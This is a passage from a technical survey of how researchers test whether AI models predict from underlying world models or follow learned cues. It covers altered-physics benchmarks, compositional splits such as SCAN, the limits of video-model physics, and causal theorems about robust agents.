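| Qwen3.7 Plus | 86.7 | 40.0 |

Given the formula and some data, Astra, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% whether or not the law was altered. The weaker models did much worse with the altered law, which is the best evidence in SciGame that models can rely on a default rule over measurements. But the altered formulas are often longer and easier to copy wrongly, which may explain some of the gap.

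The claim that priors interfere therefore fits the weaker models much better than the strongest ones. This difference doesn't appear in the strict discovery scores with four measurements, where every model scored zero on the altered classics.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, examined why a small Gemini model failed on NewtonBench. The most common type of failure they classified was a claim that the model's own data did not support, such as a misread result. In about a quarter of the classified failures, the model recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. These cases may not all be due to textbook laws, because a model can also keep a guess it made a few steps earlier.

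### Right predictions from the wrong formula

When GPT-6 Astra chose its own experiments on the altered classics, it made three attempts at each of 20 laws. Of its 60 formulas, 57 predicted every test case within tolerance (a weak success rate of 95%), but only one was exactly right (a strict success rate of 1.7%).

Part of this gap exists because the exact-match criterion is strict. In the identification tasks on original classics, Astra predicted everything within tolerance, yet only 80% of its answers counted as exact matches. Astra had the correct formula, so the other 20% presumably failed because of how it wrote the formula.

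Zhao and colleagues also found that strong models tend to fit the data with polynomials instead of looking for a form that makes physical sense. Such a fit can be very accurate within the range of the data but useless outside it. Suppose a force follows the altered gravity law, with a strength of 1 at a distance of 1. A system measures it at distances of 1, 1.5 and 2 and fits a quadratic curve through the three points. Between 1 and 2, the curve stays within 4% of the true force. At a distance of 4, it gives about 2.24, roughly 18 times the true force of 0.125.

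SciGame's test cases are new, but they come from the same range of inputs in which the system can experiment. A system could therefore predict them accurately without finding the rule, just by fitting a good curve. A tester could tell the difference by preventing experiments in part of the range and then asking for predictions in that part.

Exact matching has the opposite fault of rejecting formulas whose mistakes hardly matter. Murphy gives an example from enzyme chemistry in which the true reaction rate depends only on the amounts of enzyme and one other substance. A rival system's formula also included the concentration of an inhibitor, raised to the power 0.002. Increasing that concentration a hundredfold would change the predicted rate by less than 1%. The formula easily passed the prediction test but would fail an exact match.

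Measurement noise can have a similar effect. When Zheng and colleagues added a tiny amount of noise to NewtonBench, GPT-5-mini recovered noticeably fewer laws exactly. As they increased the noise, exact recovery kept falling, but prediction error stayed fairly stable.

Murphy scores a system on held-out experiments rather than on whether it finds the true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can lead to similar predictions even under intervention. A system can also have a usable model of a rule without being able to write down the equation, so this seems the better way to test whether it derives its expectations, provided that the held-out experiments go beyond what a fitted curve could predict.

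A system can also describe a law well but predict its results poorly. When GPT-5.6 Terra chose its own experiments on the altered recent laws, its explanations averaged 0.815 out of 1 for scientific correctness, as judged by GPT-6 Astra, but its formulas averaged only 0.060 for prediction. It could often describe roughly how the inputs affected the outcome but rarely produced a formula that gave the right numbers.

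### Recovering the part that memory cannot supply

An altered law usually keeps much of the original, so a system can get part of the answer from memory. SciLaws-Parallel, the half of SciLaws-Bench that uses altered laws, scores the familiar and new parts separately. Huang and colleagues start each of its 118 problems from a published formula and change its structure, often by adding a term. They fit the new formula's coefficients to real data, then add noise based on how far the data depart from the fitted formula.

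The system starts with no measurements and chooses which inputs to try, within a fixed budget. It can also run code to compare formulas. A judging model scores the answer 0.5 for recovering the published form, 0.75 for also finding most of the added terms, and 1 for the complete altered law.

Huang and colleagues compared these scores with their recall audit, which had tested whether models could write the published formula without seeing data. The models recovered at least the published form in 92% of attempts for the 11 formulas that all 14 models recalled, and in 61% for the 46 that none recalled. They recovered the full altered law in only 12% to 13% of attempts, however well they knew the original.

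The fall from 92% to 61% suggests that memory helps with the published part. Memory may not be the whole reason, because widely recalled formulas also tend to be simpler and so easier to find from data. The flat rate for the full law is more informative, because full recovery should have been higher for the well-known formulas if knowing the original helped much in finding the addition.

A familiar formula may even make models stop too soon. Among attempts that recovered at least the published form, about 14% went on to find the full law when the original was well known, compared with about 20% when no model had recalled it. On the problem based on the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption, all 14 models recovered the published form and none found the full altered law. But only 11 of the formulas were well known, so a few unusually hard additions could explain the difference.

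Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. GPT-6 recovered the full law in 42% of all problems, while GPT-4o-mini never did. GPT-6 still recovered it in 39% of the problems whose published formula no model had recalled, so its success depended little on whether it could recite that formula.

SciLaws-Parallel doesn't score predictions, so a system that missed one small term gets no credit for any accurate predictions its formula might still make. The low rates at which models recover the complete structure therefore probably understate how often they could predict what the altered world would do.

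### Noticing a change without being told to look

All these tests tell the system that there is a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead put language models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and tell them only to explore freely and report what they learn. The models can push, throw and hold objects, and can design simple apparatus such as a pendulum. Fourteen scenes each have one altered law, and a fifteenth follows ordinary physics as a control.

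In one scene, heavier objects fall more slowly, so a ball with four times the standard mass accelerates half as fast. In another, a green ball takes on a red ball's launch velocity 12 seconds after the red ball is launched. The prompt doesn't mark these events as strange. If a model treats them as strange, its reaction is evidence that it expected something else, even though nobody asked for a prediction.

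In one pair of runs, a hidden force drove the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any movable object switched the force off for 10 seconds. GPT-6 Astra was holding the blue ball when the red one started to move by itself. It postponed its planned collision test, timed the delay, and checked whether pushing the blue ball would also stop the red one. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and continued with its plan. This doesn't show that Gemini expected the ball to move, because it may have found the event odd without investigating it.

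What a system does next can be more revealing than its reaction to the moving ball, since a cue-follower that had only stored "a ball at rest stays at rest" could also react. In a scene where balls swap colours when they touch, Astra saw a red and a blue ball change colour in one collision and change back in the next. This was consistent with a swap, but also with a rule that each ball switches between red and blue. Astra then tried two red balls, which should stay red if they swap and turn blue if they switch, and they stayed red. To choose that test, Astra had to work out what each rule implied for a case it had not yet seen.

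#### How often the models found the law

Astra made a full discovery in 7 of its 42 runs on the altered scenes (16.7%). The other 11 models made none. To count as a full discovery, a report had to identify the law, including which objects it affected and what triggered it, and support all its claims with experiments. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the reports.

A model that scores zero may therefore still have noticed something. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 7 runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. One of Astra's reports established that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but failed because it didn't establish how the force depended on distance. That partial knowledge would be enough to predict that two such balls will move toward each other. Yang and colleagues did not ask for such predictions, so their discovery rate measures something much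 closer to strict success than to weak success.

The control scene shows why a tester can't just count reports of strange events. Of the 36 control reports, 13 failed because they claimed a change that wasn't there or gave an unsupported explanation of ordinary physics. For example, when a ball travelled further on a decorative tile, DeepSeek-Flash reported that the tile had less friction, although the ball had already been moving before each push. None of Astra's control reports failed.

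Yang and colleagues told Astra to find any altered law and gave it a clue for each scene, to test how much of the difficulty lay in noticing the change. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6%, or 12 of 42 runs, so it still failed to establish the full law in most runs after being told where to look. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't help, because Astra stopped after about 40 turns in either case, sometimes with questions still open.

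## Familiar rules in combinations never trained

A recombination test, such as the TailWorld collision benchmark, presents a system with situations beyond its training without adding or changing any rules. Only certain pairings of familiar rules and conditions are new. Researchers have used such tests on language and image systems for years. The results depend heavily on how many pairings remain in the training data.

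### Making the split

Suppose the switch box has a dial with four settings, which make a device come on at once, after five seconds, in pulses, or for exactly one minute. The dial can control a lamp, a fan, a bell or a flag, so there are 16 pairings of a setting and a device. The tester trains the system on 12 of them and withholds four:

| Dial setting | Lamp | Fan | Bell | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
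| At once | trained | trained | trained | withheld |
| After five seconds | trained | trained | withheld | trained |
| In pulses | trained | withheld | trained | trained |
| For one minute | withheld | trained | trained | trained |

Every setting appears in training with three devices, and every device with three settings, so a wrong answer can't be due to an unfamiliar setting or device. A system that stores whole cases has no entry for a pulsing fan, so it may copy a similar case and predict a pulsing lamp or a fan that runs steadily. A system that has learned separately what each setting does and which device is connected can combine the two and answer correctly.

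The tester could withhold more pairings, but only up to a point. If training contains just four, one in each row and column, the setting and the device always change together. If the bell is then the only device that ever pulses, either the dial setting or the bell could be the cause, and the training data would not show which. Failure would therefore be weak evidence about how a system makes its predictions. With 15 pairings in training, the missing one has so many close neighbours that copying their results may almost be enough to predict it.

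Testers should therefore report how the score changes with the number of trained pairings. A system that uses rules should do well as soon as training separates the effect of the setting from that of the device, while one that relies on similar cases should improve gradually as training covers more pairings.

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in small steps. They trained the models from scratch on simple drawings, so they knew exactly which combinations were in each model's training data. The table gives the percentage accuracy on withheld combinations for one of the two properties in each pair.

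| Properties combined | Property scored | 25% of combinations trained | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100 |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100 |
| Colour and number | Number | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| Shape and number | Shape | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Most of these models appear to combine properties perfectly in the last column but hardly at all in the first. The shape and number models are the exception. At 75%, they mostly drew objects that touched, which the scoring software merged into one, so their low scores may have little to do with combining properties.

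In these runs, more combinations also meant more images. Sethi and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment on colour and shape in which they fixed the total at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images. Accuracy rose with the number of combinations, even though each combination had fewer images. Adding images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy.

Accuracy on withheld combinations seems to depend on how many other elements each element is paired with in training. With about 15,000 images, accuracy was near 40% when each shape appeared with an average of two colours, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more.

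### SCAN and the verb "jump"

The best-known recombination splits come from SCAN, a small artificial language that Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* to test neural networks. SCAN has 20,910 commands, such as "walk left and run", and the network has to translate each into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. The meaning of any command follows from the meanings of its words, so a network that had learned the rules could translate all of them.

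Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network, a type that handles text one word at a time. These are the scores of the best design on each split:

| Withheld from training | Best score on withheld commands |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions (training stops at 22) | 20.8% |
| All combined uses of "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combined uses of "jump" | 1.2% |

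In the last two splits, the network saw the withheld command alone many times, and saw other verbs in every kind of combination. The large difference between them arises because turning left is also part of other commands, such as "walk left", which means to turn left and then walk. The network therefore saw that action in many contexts, while the action JUMP appeared only as the translation of "jump" by itself.

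Even the success with "turn left" does not seem to come from using a rule. One network that Lake and Baroni examined correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 commands it got wrong combined another command with either a plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice".

The "jump" split may seem unfair, because nothing in training shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. To address this, Lake and Baroni added some combined uses of "jump" to the training set. The network translated 38.3% of the other combined commands correctly after training on eight of them, 77.8% after 16, and 88.4% after 32. They point out that a system that uses a rule should switch from failure to success much more abruptly.

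A system can also do well on SCAN for other reasons. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that the benchmark doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. For example, on the random split, Lake and Baroni trained a network on only 2% of the commands, and it got about 54% of the rest right. But every command without "and" or "after" that occurred in the test set, whether alone or within a longer command, had also appeared in training.

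### Practising recombination

Newer network designs alone did not solve the "jump" problem. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) report that an ordinary transformer got 99.27% of the combined "jump" commands wrong. They then trained the same kind of network to recombine familiar parts, using a method they call *meta-learning for compositionality*.

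For their main experiment, they trained a network on 100,000 small tasks, each with a randomly generated language. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle, "wif" a green circle, and "fep" an instruction to repeat the preceding circle three times. The network receives some example phrases with their translations, including "dax fep", and a new phrase to translate, such as "wif fep". The right answer is three green circles. The words have different meanings in the next task, so remembering them doesn't help, and the network has to work out the meanings from the examples.

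On SCAN, a version of this method reduced the error on "jump" from 99.27% to 0.22%, but the error was 100% on commands that needed longer action sequences than those in training.

Lake and Baroni also compared the network with 25 people on a language that neither had seen. People gave the answer that followed the rules 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers. This similarity is not very informative, because the researchers deliberately included typical human mistakes in the training answers, at about the rate people make them. More impressively, the best version of the network got every answer right when it gave its most probable response.

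#### A general skill or a larger training set

Critics argue that the method mostly expands the range of familiar tasks. The original "jump" test measured whether a network could use a word in combinations after seeing it only alone, and the new training has the network practice exactly that repeatedly. Lake and Baroni largely accept this limit. They conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks overall, even if its particular phrases are new, but that it won't by itself extend to other kinds of task.

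In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested how closely test rules have to resemble training rules. Every training language had four words for colours and three for operations. No operation produced more than eight circles, so training could include "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". They found that the network had trouble with rules even slightly outside its training range and behaved inconsistently on many problems within it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) likewise reports several failures to combine words correctly.

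This conflicts with Lake and Baroni's report that their best network inferred some operations it had never practised, though both results may hold if those operations were close to ones it had practised. Goodale and Mascarenhas also point out that the main comparison with people used only one set of three operations, with the words and colours shuffled, so success there is little evidence of success on other sets.

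Test scores cannot settle part of the dispute. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". They argued that a theory of the mind should explain why people who have one of these abilities also have the other. Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that a network could handle every combination correctly and still leave this unexplained, because a list of all the sentences would also cover every combination without explaining the link.

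Requiring an explanation seems too strict for testing predictions. A network that correctly translates a word whose meaning has just changed has not looked up a stored translation, so it has learned some skill in combining from its training. But that skill seems limited to languages much like those it was trained on. A tester could measure how far the skill extends by adding a fourth operation, or asking for nine repetitions, and plotting the score against the number and variety of training languages.

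### Longer and larger cases

The failures on long SCAN commands involve a different kind of novelty. The rules and their pairings may all be familiar, but the system has to apply them more times than it ever did in training. Success may depend on how the system produces its answer.

In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained language models to find a path through grids of up to 10 by 10 squares and tested them on grids of up to 20 by 20. Models trained to write only the path, or to trace it back before giving it, failed to plan complete routes on the larger grids. Models trained to write out the possible moves from each square until they reached the goal did much better, succeeding more than 40% of the time on grids well above the highest complexity in training.

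Video generators show a similar effect. *ViDecide* (2026) trains them on Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes up to three boxes onto targets, and tests them with four or five boxes. It also tests them on FlowFree, in which the player connects coloured dots, using boards one size larger than any in training. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none of these puzzles, while models that generated one frame at a time solved 32% to 51%. A further round of training raised this to 38% to 74%.

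A model that works frame by frame can repeat the same small step, which probably makes it easier to continue past the length of its training videos. On the larger FlowFree boards, the solutions were longer than any training video, and the model still stopped once it had solved the board.

### Moving balls and copied cases

In physics, a tester can measure how wrong a prediction is as well as whether it is wrong. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video models from scratch on simulated scenes in which a ball moved at constant speed, two balls had a perfectly elastic collision, or a ball fell under gravity. The models were given the first three frames, enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest.

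They tested the models on new videos with sizes and speeds inside and outside the training range. For balls at constant speed, a large model trained on three million videos had an average velocity error of 0.012 inside the range, close to the measuring method's own error of 0.010. Outside the range, the model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large.

More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a medium-sized model, the error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million, even though the law is simple: the ball only has to keep moving at the same speed.

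#### What the models did instead

In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues trained the model only on balls with speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0. When the opening frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the trained ranges. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the model mostly generated the in-between speeds correctly.

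They interpret this as copying the nearest training case. Another result seems to support this interpretation, though it also shows that "nearest" can be a vague term. They trained one model on fast balls moving right and another on fast balls moving in both directions, then showed each a slow ball moving right. The second model occasionally made the ball reverse direction.

A model that compared cases only by velocity would not make this error, because a ball moving right at a speed of 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 (a difference of 1.5) than to one moving left at 2.5 (a difference of 3.5). The model must have compared them in some other way, perhaps because a slow ball barely moves in three frames and its direction is hard to see. Copying can explain almost any error unless the tester can say in advance which case counts as nearest.

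Kang and colleagues therefore tested which features the model matches. They trained it on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames with a blue ball or a red square. Across 1,400 tests, every blue ball turned into a square and every red square turned into a ball. In similar comparisons, the model kept colour over size, size over speed, and speed over shape.

These training sets have the same weakness as the dial with only four trained pairings, because colour and shape always vary together. Every training video fits both "blue things are squares" and "things keep their shape". The second rule would have given the right answer, since the opening frames clearly showed a ball. The result is good evidence of which rule this model follows when both fit its training, but it doesn't show that a model with more varied training would do the same.

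#### New combinations of objects

For their recombination test, Kang and colleagues used more complicated scenes in which objects fall and hit each other. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. They withheld ten and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the rest, with 100,000 videos for each combination. People then judged how many of the generated videos looked physically wrong:

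| Trained combinations | Looked wrong, trained combinations | Looked wrong, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The set of six scenes is well designed because it includes every pair of object types. Eight types form 28 pairs, and six scenes with four objects each have room for 36. The model had therefore seen every pair, but it still went wrong in two thirds of the new scenes.

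Going from 6 to 60 combinations made a very large difference, but the reason is less clear because the largest set also had ten times as many videos. Sethi and colleagues' experiment with a fixed number of images supports the view that variety matters more than volume, at least for simple drawings.

Training on 60 of the 70 combinations also makes copying easier. Each withheld combination has 16 neighbours that differ from it by one object, and at least seven of them must be in training because only ten combinations are withheld. A video can also look right to a person even when the objects end up in the wrong places, so the 90% of videos that passed may include many incorrect predictions.

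The results of some of the smaller experiments are harder to explain as copying a whole training case. In one training set, half the videos showed a blue square moving while a red ball stayed still, and the other half showed the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. When both objects moved in the test, the model generated both motions correctly. It must at least have learned the two motions separately enough to combine them in one video.

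#### Extrapolation by luck

Sethi and colleagues found a similar limit outside the training range. Their models learned to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels and succeeded reliably only up to 24. For rotation, however, the result depended on the random seed, which determines such things as a network's starting weights. The researchers trained ten models, differing only in seed, on arrows pointing at angles from 45 to 315 degrees. Four models drew the missing angles with an average error below 2 degrees, three had average errors of 8 to 15 degrees, and three failed badly near zero, the angle farthest from training.

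All ten models were perfect on the angles they had trained on. The same data and design can therefore produce one model that extends a regularity and another that doesn't, and the average accuracy of 68% describes neither. A tester who trains only one model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the method.

### New forces and chained laws

Kang and colleagues trained their models from scratch. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead adapted six large video models already trained on general video. The models had to show how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. Each model receives a picture of the lamp and a record of the ceiling's movement, and generates 12 seconds of video in two-second pieces.

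The researchers tested whether the models were replaying training videos by halving the shaking partway through, stopping it or switching it to another pattern. No training record contained a change like this. They then compared the change in the lamp's motion with the change calculated from the equations of motion. The most accurate model, Wan, followed 60 of the 63 edits, and the weakest followed 27. The other four followed between 53 and 63.

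This is much better evidence that the model learned a rule than accuracy on new earthquakes would be, because a model that ignored the edit would fail. Copying could still help with parts of the task, since two seconds of halved shaking may look like two seconds of a weaker earthquake.

The researchers also tested a regularity that was barely visible in training. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. If T₀ is the time for a very small swing and θ is the largest angle in radians, the time is approximately

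T = T₀ (1 + θ² / 16)

A pendulum swing of 60 degrees takes about 7% longer than one of 10 degrees. This effect accounts for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos, but five of the six models still reproduced it when given two seconds of the swing first.

Given only a single picture of the lamp held at 60 degrees, just one of those five models, Wan, still reproduced the effect, in three of four runs. Another model, Hunyuan, could continue a swing correctly, but in its videos from the single picture the lamp stayed frozen in the air. Hunyuan evidently failed to work out the starting conditions, so this result does not show that it had not learned how pendulums move.

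#### Gravity in the prompt

These models were trained with a record of the force as an input. General video models do much worse when a prompt only states the physical conditions. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pictures of everyday scenes, with prompts that specified gravity, friction or an object's initial speed. They then searched for the simulator settings that best reproduced each generated video.

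The gravity in the videos barely depended on the gravity in the prompt. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if they always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated, ranged from −0.13 to 0.16. For correct simulations it was 0.77. Given a prompt with the Moon's gravity of 1.62 metres per second squared, the model MiniMax-H3 produced motion that matched 11.8, which is much closer to the Earth's 9.8. Moving objects and weak gravity are both familiar from ordinary video and text, but the model evidently did not combine them.

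PhysResponse also includes pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, a fast book knocks a can onto a shelf, while a slower book leaves it on the table. For cases near such a turning point, MiniMax-H3 produced the right outcome about 67% of the time with one style of prompt. If its successes on the two scenes in a pair were independent, it would get both right in about 45% of pairs, but it did so in only 23%. The figures cover somewhat different cases, but they suggest that the model often generates the same outcome for both scenes.

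After fine-tuning on simulated videos with varied conditions, models made smaller errors in gravity, friction and speed, even for types of interaction left out of the fine-tuning. This is recombination, because the models were trained on varied conditions and had to apply them to different events.

#### One law after another

In *Apple-π* (2026), some scenes follow a single law and others chain several, as when a ball rolls down a ramp and then flies through the air. The best video model, Seedance 2.0, scored between 0.450 and 0.510 out of 1 on the three groups of single-law scenes and 0.389 on the chained ones. Most other models also did worse on the chained scenes, but VBVR-Wan2.2 scored higher on them (0.387) than on scenes with gravity alone (0.347).

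The drop doesn't show that new combinations are the problem. Balls rolling off ramps are common in ordinary videos, so these chains may well have been in training. Errors also carry over from one law to the next. If a model makes a ball leave a horizontal table 10% too fast, the ball will land 10% too far from the table even if the model gets the fall right. A tester could separate carried-over errors from trouble with the combination itself by restarting the scene with the correct speed at the point where the second law takes over.

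### Rules scattered over training documents

The pieces a language model combines can also be statements in separate training documents. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including Pangolin, the chatbot mentioned earlier that answers in German. The training text described what Pangolin does but contained no examples of its replies. When the researchers later asked a model to answer as Pangolin, without showing it the description again, it sometimes replied in German. This worked only when training included many rewordings of each description, and larger models did better.

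The model already knew how to write German, and as we have seen, an association between the name and the language might be enough.

In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues set a task that a model could not solve from a single association. They fine-tuned a model on statements giving the distances between known cities and an unknown city identified only by a number. Each distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around a known one, so locating it takes several distances. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, with no distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

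In another experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, a model trained only on individual input-output pairs from an unknown function could write a definition of the function and work backwards from an output to an input. The researchers found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated structures.

No single document contained the answer, so these results rule out simple recall. But the model may have combined the documents mostly during training, because the easiest way to predict all the distances is to treat the number as another name for Paris, whose location the model already knows. It may then only have to look up facts about Paris during the test. A harder test would use an invented town in open country and ask for its distance from a city that none of the training documents mentioned.

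In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of training records affects a model's ability to learn a rule from them. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on records of what happened to particular objects when actions were taken in simple artificial worlds. The model then had to decide which actions were possible in new situations, or predict their results, with no records in the prompt.

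More varied training examples helped here too. Increasing the source examples from 50 to 1,600, with the number of training steps fixed, raised the model's accuracy at identifying possible actions from 39.0% to 61.8%. However, the model learned the same rules less well when it also had to learn others. On 200 questions about five types of action, it predicted the exact result 98.7% of the time when training covered only those five types and 47.7% when it covered 20.

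The rules behind those 200 questions were the same in both cases. The total amount of training was also the same, so the model probably had less training on each type of action when there were 20, which may explain much of the fall. The model is tiny by current standards, and a larger one might learn 20 types of action without difficulty.

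## What success and failure show about an underlying model

A test result favours a world model only if a system with a world model would have been more likely to produce it than a system without one. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more likely:

LR = P(result, if the system uses a world model) / P(result, if it follows cues)

To get the odds of a world model after the test, we multiply the odds we gave it before the test by this ratio. If we thought cue-following was ten times as likely as a world model, and the result has a ratio of 20, a world model is now twice as likely as cue-following. On the original switch box, the lookup table and the rule chain give the same answers, so every trial has a ratio of 1 and even a million correct answers leave the odds unchanged.

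### An example with six options

A hypothetical test has 12 questions, each about a different box whose rules have changed. Every question has six options, so random guessing is right one time in six. One option is right under the new rule, one is the answer in the old lookup table, and the other four are wrong under both. Suppose a system with a world model picks the right answer 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other five options. A cue-follower picks the old table's answer 80% of the time and spreads its remaining choices evenly over the other five.

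| Answer chosen | World model | Cue-follower | Guesser | Ratio, model to cue-follower | Ratio, model to guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right under the new rule | 80% | 4% | 16.7% | 20 | 4.8 |
| Old table's answer | 4% | 80% | 16.7% | 1/20 | 0.24 |
| Any one of the other four | 4% | 4% | 16.7% | 1 | 0.24 |

Suppose two systems each get four questions right, twice what we would expect from guessing. The first gives the old table's answer on the other eight. Its ratio is 20⁴ / 20⁸, or 1 to 160,000, which overwhelmingly favours cue-following over a world model. The second gives the old table's answer twice and makes six other errors. Its ratio is 20⁴ / 20², or 400 to 1 in favour of a world model, but guessing explains its answers better than either, by about 170 to 1 over a world model. The two systems therefore probably work in different ways, despite having the same score.

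If the tester leaves the old table's answer out of the options, the cue-follower has to guess. A right answer then has a ratio of only 4.8, and the tester can no longer tell a cue-follower from a guesser by their errors.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the answers are independent. If all 12 questions were about one changed rule, a single misreading could make every answer wrong, and the test would provide little more evidence than one question. A tester can measure the cue-follower's percentages by running a cue-following program on the test, but the world model's percentages are harder to measure and may be little more than a guess. The ratio also depends on which rival the world model is compared with. The same right answer may have a ratio close to 1 if the rival is a system that joins two stored pairings.

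### Explanations that survive a success

A system that copies the nearest trained case can pass a test whenever that case gives the right answer. Kang and colleagues' work on video models showed how hard it is to say which case is nearest. The tester therefore has to define "nearest" in advance and choose questions for which the nearest case gives a wrong answer, as in the six-option test.

Learning during the test is easier to underestimate. Suppose a tester reverses the lamp-fan rule on the switch box, asks 40 questions about the fan, ten for each of the four possible presses, and reveals the outcome after each question. A cue-follower that overwrites a row after one error gets only the first question on each press wrong and scores 90%. A model-holder that needs two observations to work out the reversal scores 95%. The scores are close, but only the model-holder gets the first question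 right on the last two presses to be introduced.

The remaining alternative explanation is a learned strategy that produces the same behaviour as a world model on its training tasks. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on many short games using *model-free* reinforcement learning, which adjusts choices according to reward without building a model of the environment. The network received its last action and reward as inputs. They then froze its weights, so it could adapt to a new game only through changes in its internal activity.

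One game was the *two-step task*, which neuroscientists use to distinguish planning from habit. In a simplified version, the player goes left or right. Left leads to room X 75% of the time and to room Y otherwise, and right does the reverse. In each game, one room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Planning and habit lead to different choices after a player goes right, ends up in room X by the less likely route, and gets a reward. A player who repeats rewarded choices goes right again, while one who uses the connections between choices and rooms goes left, which is more likely to lead back to X.

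The network went left, and its choices consistently matched the pattern expected from planning. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes the same effect in the group's 2018 paper, where they proposed that the prefrontal cortex learns in a similar way.

Wang and colleagues caution that other interpretations of the choices are possible. The connections never changed between games, so a table with four lines would produce the same pattern:

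- reward in X: go left
- no reward in X: go right
- reward in Y: go right
- no reward in Y: go left

This table contains nothing about where left and right lead. The tester could expose the table by swapping the connections, so that left mostly leads to Y, and letting the player see the change. A player using the table would still go left after a reward in X.

Another of their experiments suggests that such strategies do depend on what stayed constant in training. Some networks were trained on pairs of slot machines whose chances of paying out always added up to 1, so each machine gave information about the other. When tested on independent machines, these networks did worse than networks that had been trained on them.

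A network trained on games with changing connections might learn to track the connections too. If it could handle any connections the tester chose, it would be hard to name anything a world model has that the network lacks. Two sets of theorems make this idea precise.

### What a robust agent's choices reveal

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision, such as a bet, in an environment that somebody has altered. The agent knows what the alteration was but can't practise under the new conditions. For example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment, and has to make good decisions there without experimenting on them.

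The environment is a *causal Bayesian network*, which consists of a diagram showing which variables directly affect which others and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. A *local intervention* changes one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing it at a value. The agent must do well after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and that the decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine the payoff.

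If the agent always decides optimally, its decisions are enough to recover the whole causal network among the variables that affect its payoff, including any it can't observe. This holds for almost all such environments, and the exceptions are finely balanced cases. If the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible by up to δ, the recovered probabilities have errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the recovered network may lack weak causal links.

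The method is to find the point at which the agent changes its bet. Suppose a lit lamp starts a fan 80% of the time, and the agent bets on whether the fan will turn. The tester announces that she will force the lamp on with probability q and otherwise hold the fan still. The fan then turns with probability 0.8q, so a good agent bets on "turning" once 0.8q exceeds 0.5, which is when q passes 0.625. A tester who doesn't know the 80% figure can vary q, see where the bet changes, and calculate 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

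This is very close to an altered-rule test in which the tester states the change. The later theorem by Richens and colleagues covers new goals in an unchanged environment. It assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. Under these assumptions, the probabilities can be estimated from the agent's choices. Suppose a switch lights a lamp 70% of the time. The agent's first action commits it to one of two goals, either lighting the lamp at most k times in 50 presses or lighting it more than k times. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" up to k = 34 and "at most k" from k = 35. Dividing the switching point, 35, by the 50 presses gives the 70%.

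The error limit given earlier for that theorem is much less useful for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001 and a perfect agent can handle n = 51 sub-goals in sequence, the limit is about 0.006, or six times the event's probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without modeling rare events accurately.

#### Why a finite test falls short

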